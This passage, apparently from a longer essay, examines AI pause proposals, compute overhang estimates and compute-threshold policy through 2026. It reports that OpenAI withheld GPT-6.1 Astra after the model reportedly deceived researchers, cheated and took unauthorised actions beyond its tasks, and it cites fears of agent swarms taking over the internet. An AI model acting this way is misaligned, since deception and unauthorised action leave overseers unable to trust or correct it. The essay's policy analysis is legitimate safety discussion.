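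It is harder to judge how well OpenAI kept to its own framework. The framework required it to halt development of a Critical model, but OpenAI slowed development instead. The company could reply that it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also revising the framework. Its new monitoring added about 20% to the compute it needed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after the first warning. The new rules may well be stricter, but a company that can rewrite its rules as a model approaches the limit can also loosen them, and outsiders may struggle to tell which it has done.

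### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Astra now gave up less easily on a task, but that the company had to weigh this gain against unauthorised actions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and to do things outside its assigned tasks.

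Beaumont wrote that OpenAI was delaying the model's release, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI would not release it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers seem to have waited about a month longer than planned for an upgrade.

This is the best example so far of OpenAI applying a safety standard as Altman had described to the senators. It tested a finished model, found that it misbehaved and did not sell it. But the decision came after training, when the model could already have caused trouble inside the company. OpenAI addressed that danger in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. It described keeping models in sealed-off environments during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when its own staff use them, and adding further protections after release. It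 also wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

### Altman backs a slowdown

By then Altman had publicly supported slowing the whole industry. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Altman told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

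On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for an immediate slowdown. He thought the Hugging Face incident could have been far worse. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

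Altman replied on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He added that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, according to Gupta's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he also said the shift towards safety would have downsides but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies.

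Amodei asked for much less than the Future of Life Institute had in 2023. He wanted capabilities to improve more slowly, not to stop at the level of a particular model, and wrote that progress would "still seem fast". In November he proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

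Altman's new position is closer to what OpenAI wrote in February 2023 about limiting growth "at some point". He took three and a half years to agree with the institute that this point had come, and by then AI systems were far more capable.

Amodei also saw a legal obstacle to the kind of voluntary agreement the institute had hoped for. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, so he asked Washington for a narrow waiver to let them discuss safety (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. A slowdown could protect the companies already in front, as the 2023 pause might have protected OpenAI. That is a reason to have someone else set the terms, but it does not rebut Amodei's warning about the agents.

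### Who decides when to stop

Berkowitz wrote that, with so much money at stake, it can be hard to imagine companies restraining themselves, especially if they are unsure whether their competitors will. Siddiqui was sceptical of OpenAI's assurances and pointed out that the company was short of compute in September. It had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company without enough chips gives up less by postponing a training run, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell how much of a slowdown is due to caution.

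OpenAI now accepts part of this criticism. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks (Lehane, 2026). He asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. This position differs sharply from Altman's testimony of May 2025. Lehane also promised that OpenAI would "slow or stop" work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard if continuing posed an "unacceptable" risk, though OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable until Congress acts.

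Anthropic has offered outside evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Altman called the idea great and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with that much access could reveal that a company was ignoring its own rules, but the offer doesn't give them the power to stop a training run.

Altman and Brockman have since proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and says its own pause in training hurt its competitive position. It wants the first check to assess how well people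 can monitor a model, but has not yet proposed where to set the first limit or how a developer would pass the check.

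## Would a pause create an overhang?

An overhang is a stock of unused chips or better methods that would let AI capability jump once a limit on training ends. Manufacturers would go on making faster and cheaper chips during a pause, and algorithmic progress lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. If better chips and methods accumulate while nobody may train a stronger model, the first laboratory to resume could advance as far in one step as it otherwise would have in several. People who want AI to advance gradually for safety's sake therefore have a reason to oppose a pause.

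### Why OpenAI preferred an early AGI

OpenAI brought up overhang in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a month before the open letter. Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI arrives soon or much later, and by whether the takeoff, the move from AGI to far more powerful systems, is slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was an early AGI with a slow takeoff. They thought developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon. They also thought an early AGI would make a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would give researchers more time to solve the safety problem by experiment, and everyone else more time to adapt.

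The idea is that the first AGI could improve only as fast as the available chips allowed. If it arrived when chips were scarce, its makers would have to build more data centres before they could run many copies of it or train a much larger successor. If somebody discovered the same methods twenty years later, the chips needed to do this might already exist.

Altman did not mention a pause in that passage, and he used other arguments when he replied to the letter. Brockman feared that holding back would lead to a sudden jump, but he was defending OpenAI's releases, not answering the letter.

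On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, though he had not asked anyone at the company. He imagined one AI with an IQ of 200, which people could probably cope with, and another with an IQ of 1,000, which they might not be able to handle. Researchers would want as much time as possible between the two. If they have already found most of the good algorithms when the weaker AI arrives, only more compute can produce the stronger one, and nobody can buy a billion dollars' worth of chips overnight or in secret. If easy improvements remain, the weaker AI could find them itself and leap ahead unnoticed. By this reasoning, researchers should do a lot of research now so that fewer easy improvements are left for it to find.

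Alexander doubted the plan because it gives up a lot of time now for a little more later, and it works only if the companies become cautious at the right moment. The safety researchers he had spoken to said they already had as much work as they could handle with existing models.

### What the objection needs

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, used this worry to argue against a moratorium. She expected any realistic pause to exempt hardware research, because consumers, scientists and businesses all use GPUs. Once governments lifted the pause, developers could immediately use several years of hardware improvements.

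Her conclusion follows if four things are true. Chips or methods have to accumulate during the pause, and developers have to use them quickly when it ends. The steep rise has to be more dangerous than a gradual one, and the added danger has to outweigh whatever people gain from the extra time.

### How much a pause could store

Recent growth rates give a rough upper limit. According to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), the source of the figure in its title is Stanford's 2025 AI Index. That rate is equivalent to about 5.3-fold growth a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If both trends continued through a pause and nobody used any of the gains, the stock would be the product of the two:

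| Length of pause | Growth in training compute | Gain in efficiency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.3-fold | 2.4-fold | about 5.6-fold |
| One year | 5.3-fold | 6-fold | about 32-fold |
| Five years | 4,096-fold | 7,776-fold | about 32 millionfold |

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at nearly seventy times GPT-3's, before counting any improvement in methods. A six-month pause could therefore create only an overhang much smaller than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while a five-year pause could in principle create one equal to several such jumps.

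But the five-year figure is almost certainly far too high. Belrose wrote that the computing power a dollar buys in GPUs doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, a rate that would give only a fourfold increase in five years. Training compute has grown much faster because developers also bought more chips and ran them for longer. During a pause, they would have little reason to keep buying chips as quickly for training runs they were not allowed to start.

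The gain from methods is also uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the best public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. At that rate, five years would accumulate a gain of about 24-fold instead of 7,776-fold.

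The study's largest runs used about one two-millionth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and it left out both the laboratories' secret methods and reinforcement learning. The sixfold estimate is probably closer to the truth for frontier models. Still, with the lower figure for both chips and methods, the gains accumulated over five years would be about ninetyfold. The multiple could be anywhere between 90 and 32 million, so no single estimate deserves much weight.

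### Whether chips and methods would keep improving

A pause would also affect hardware trends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* points out that AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. If governments restrict AI, manufacturers will sell fewer chips and invest less in designing better ones.

This reply is good for a long halt but poor for a six-month pause. Chip factories and data centres take years to plan, and companies would still need chips to serve their existing customers. During a short pause, the stock of chips would therefore grow at close to the usual rate, though there would be little time for much to build up. During a long one, it would grow more slowly.

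Researchers might also find fewer new methods without large experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations 4 times as efficient, so a laboratory limited to small runs might discard it.

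A laboratory might also keep a design during the pause and find out only afterwards how good it was. Some of the accumulated progress would then be invisible until somebody used it, which is worse for safety than a jump that people can see coming. A limit at GPT-4's level would avoid most of this problem because laboratories could still test ideas in training runs as large as GPT-4's. The draft treaty's lower limit of 10^24 operations would leave more ideas undiscovered or untested.

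Patel and Han's result suggests that progress would not stop under either limit. Developers could keep collecting and filtering data while they wait, and in these small experiments better data accounted for most of the gain.

### The search for precedents

AI Impacts, a research group, found no good example of a technology that had stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, and then caught up quickly because its inputs had improved in the meantime. It went through several hundred graphs of technical progress, from 21 of its own case studies and a database with 135 entries. It also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

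The closest example of an overhang was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other work, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very fast for two years but did not quite return to the pre-war trend.

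The graph of progress in fibre-optic cables has the shape an overhang would produce, but that progress had stalled for technical reasons. The end of Prohibition in the United States was also a poor example, because AI Impacts could not find figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after the ban, and Americans drank less after the ban than before it.

AI Impacts suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and the people who won it usually want to extend it. The rules on recombinant DNA were stricter after the 1974 moratorium than before. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not return right away. The group concluded that an overhang was plausible for AI but should not be expected by default.

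This is useful, though not strong, evidence against treating a jump as inevitable. War or law has rarely stopped a technology while its most important input kept improving, so even several hundred graphs may contain very few real tests. One reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record fits that objection well, because its most important input improved for other reasons and progress was very fast once car builders could get it.

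Belrose also gave a political reason to expect a pause to end suddenly. As countries outside it started to catch up, those inside would come under growing pressure to lift it quickly. That seems right if only a few countries paused, but this concern would matter much less under a treaty that every major power observed.

### A steeper rise or an earlier one

Even a complete overhang would not make dangerous AI arrive earlier than it would have without a pause. If laboratories stopped for a year and then used every chip and method that had accumulated, they could reach roughly the level they would have reached without the pause, since they would have had the same chips and methods either way. They would probably fall short of that level, having missed a year of experience with large models. A company that had saved its training budget might briefly exceed it, but it would still need to find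 enough chips to buy.

So the problem with an overhang is that capability rises more steeply after the pause. Belrose thought this problem was very serious. When progress is gradual, researchers can use the previous generation of systems, which they have already tested, to help align the next. After a jump, they have less time to notice a failure and weaker tools for correcting it. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from such fast takeoffs.

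Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try also applies here. If lessons from weaker systems do not apply to stronger ones, gradual progress would not help much, and a steep rise would be less of a disadvantage than Belrose feared.

Developers could also scale up in steps after a pause. A laboratory with a hundred times as much effective compute would not have to use all of it in its next training run. Competition might push it to do so, and a rule about restarting would have helped with that. Belrose granted that governments could lift a limit gradually, but she argued that the legal limit would still rise faster than hardware would have improved without a pause, and that politicians were unlikely to follow a careful schedule.

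The benefit of a pause depends on how much safety research people could do during it. Belrose expected very little. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she wrote, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and spent their time on theories that mostly came to nothing. She feared a pause would bring back those conditions.

The comparison understates the value of a pause at GPT-4's level, because researchers could have spent years studying how GPT-4 worked and testing whether it deceived people. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”* that people were "radically unprepared on a technical level" for smarter-than-human AI and would have very little time to prepare once it existed. If he was right, even several years of slow progress would be worth a steeper rise later. But Belrose was right to oppose the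 pause if researchers would have learned almost nothing without stronger models.

### A fixed limit and a falling one

The overhang objection is weak against the Future of Life Institute's proposed six-month pause. According to Altman, OpenAI was not going to train GPT-5 in those months anyway, so the pause would have created little overhang there. Google was training Gemini, so its overhang would have been larger, but still below the upper limit of 5.6-fold.

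Under a fixed limit on compute, laboratories could also have used better methods as soon as they developed them, and only the extra chips would have gone unused. This would have reduced the overhang by letting capability rise during the pause, but the institute was trying to prevent that rise.

Yudkowsky avoided that leak by proposing a cap that would fall as methods improved. The better the cap worked, the larger the overhang would become, because researchers would keep discovering methods that nobody could use at full scale. His halt had no end date, so he was not planning for a jump afterwards, but one could still happen if the agreement collapsed or somebody broke it. After five years, a cheat might gain thousands of times more from the same number of chips than at the start.

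The cap would also become very hard to enforce. If methods improved sixfold a year, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 10^20 after five years to keep capability constant. A single Nvidia H100 chip can perform that many operations in a few days. Inspectors can find large data centres, but they could hardly monitor every computer with one good chip. Governments would therefore have to slow research into methods as well, or use the pause to advance safety research before enforcement failed.

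### OpenAI's own chips

OpenAI has done a great deal to increase the world's supply of AI chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that Altman was seeking investors for a chip-making project that might need up to $7 trillion. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years.

OpenAI's pursuit of more chips is hard to reconcile with *Planning for AGI and beyond*. If an early AGI was safer because it would have fewer chips to use, OpenAI should not have wanted far more of them by the time it arrived. The company could reply that its chips do not create an overhang because it uses them as soon as they are ready. That weakens the charge that it is building up unused chips that would allow a sudden jump in capabilities after a pause. But it does not answer the original worry about takeoff, since a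 laboratory that built an AGI could move chips from serving customers to running thousands of AI researchers.

OpenAI cannot consistently cite scarce compute as a reason to build AGI soon while working to end the scarcity. This is true even if it had good commercial reasons to expand, and even though its rivals were buying chips too.

### When methods matter more than compute

By 2026, algorithmic progress had become a problem for any pause defined by compute. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These models were far more capable than GPT-4 but used at most about five times the usual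 estimate of its training compute.

A limit at GPT-4's compute since March 2023 might therefore have held back capability much less than its supporters hoped. It is hard to know how much less, because researchers found many of the new methods by experimenting with large amounts of compute, and Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

His colleague Sam McCandlish concluded that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations can miss some very capable models, and that by itself it did not cover the Hugging Face incident, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25, which is below most estimates of GPT-4's training compute. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. If so, new methods would accumulate faster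 during a pause on large runs now than they would have in 2023, unless the pause also limited the use of AI in research.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's figures really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. If a frontier model needs so few chips, a group with an unmonitored cluster may soon be able to train one. A user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's claim covered only "most" of its models, so its strongest ones may have used more compute. The caution is fair, but the threshold would still miss models strong enough to matter.

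OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed setting common limits partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Loss falls when developers use better methods as well as when they use more compute, so a loss limit would catch some of the progress that a compute limit misses. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

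A limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might bring alignment risks. He would rather test what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work on new AI systems they do.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the experiments instead. AI companies would disclose how they use their chips, have an independent auditor check the figures, and move most of their research compute to serving customers and to safety work. In their example, a company cuts the share of compute it uses to make models more capable from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The proposal would slow the discovery of new methods more than a limit on the largest training runs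 would. The chips would stay in use, but a company could switch them back to research very quickly if the agreement ended.
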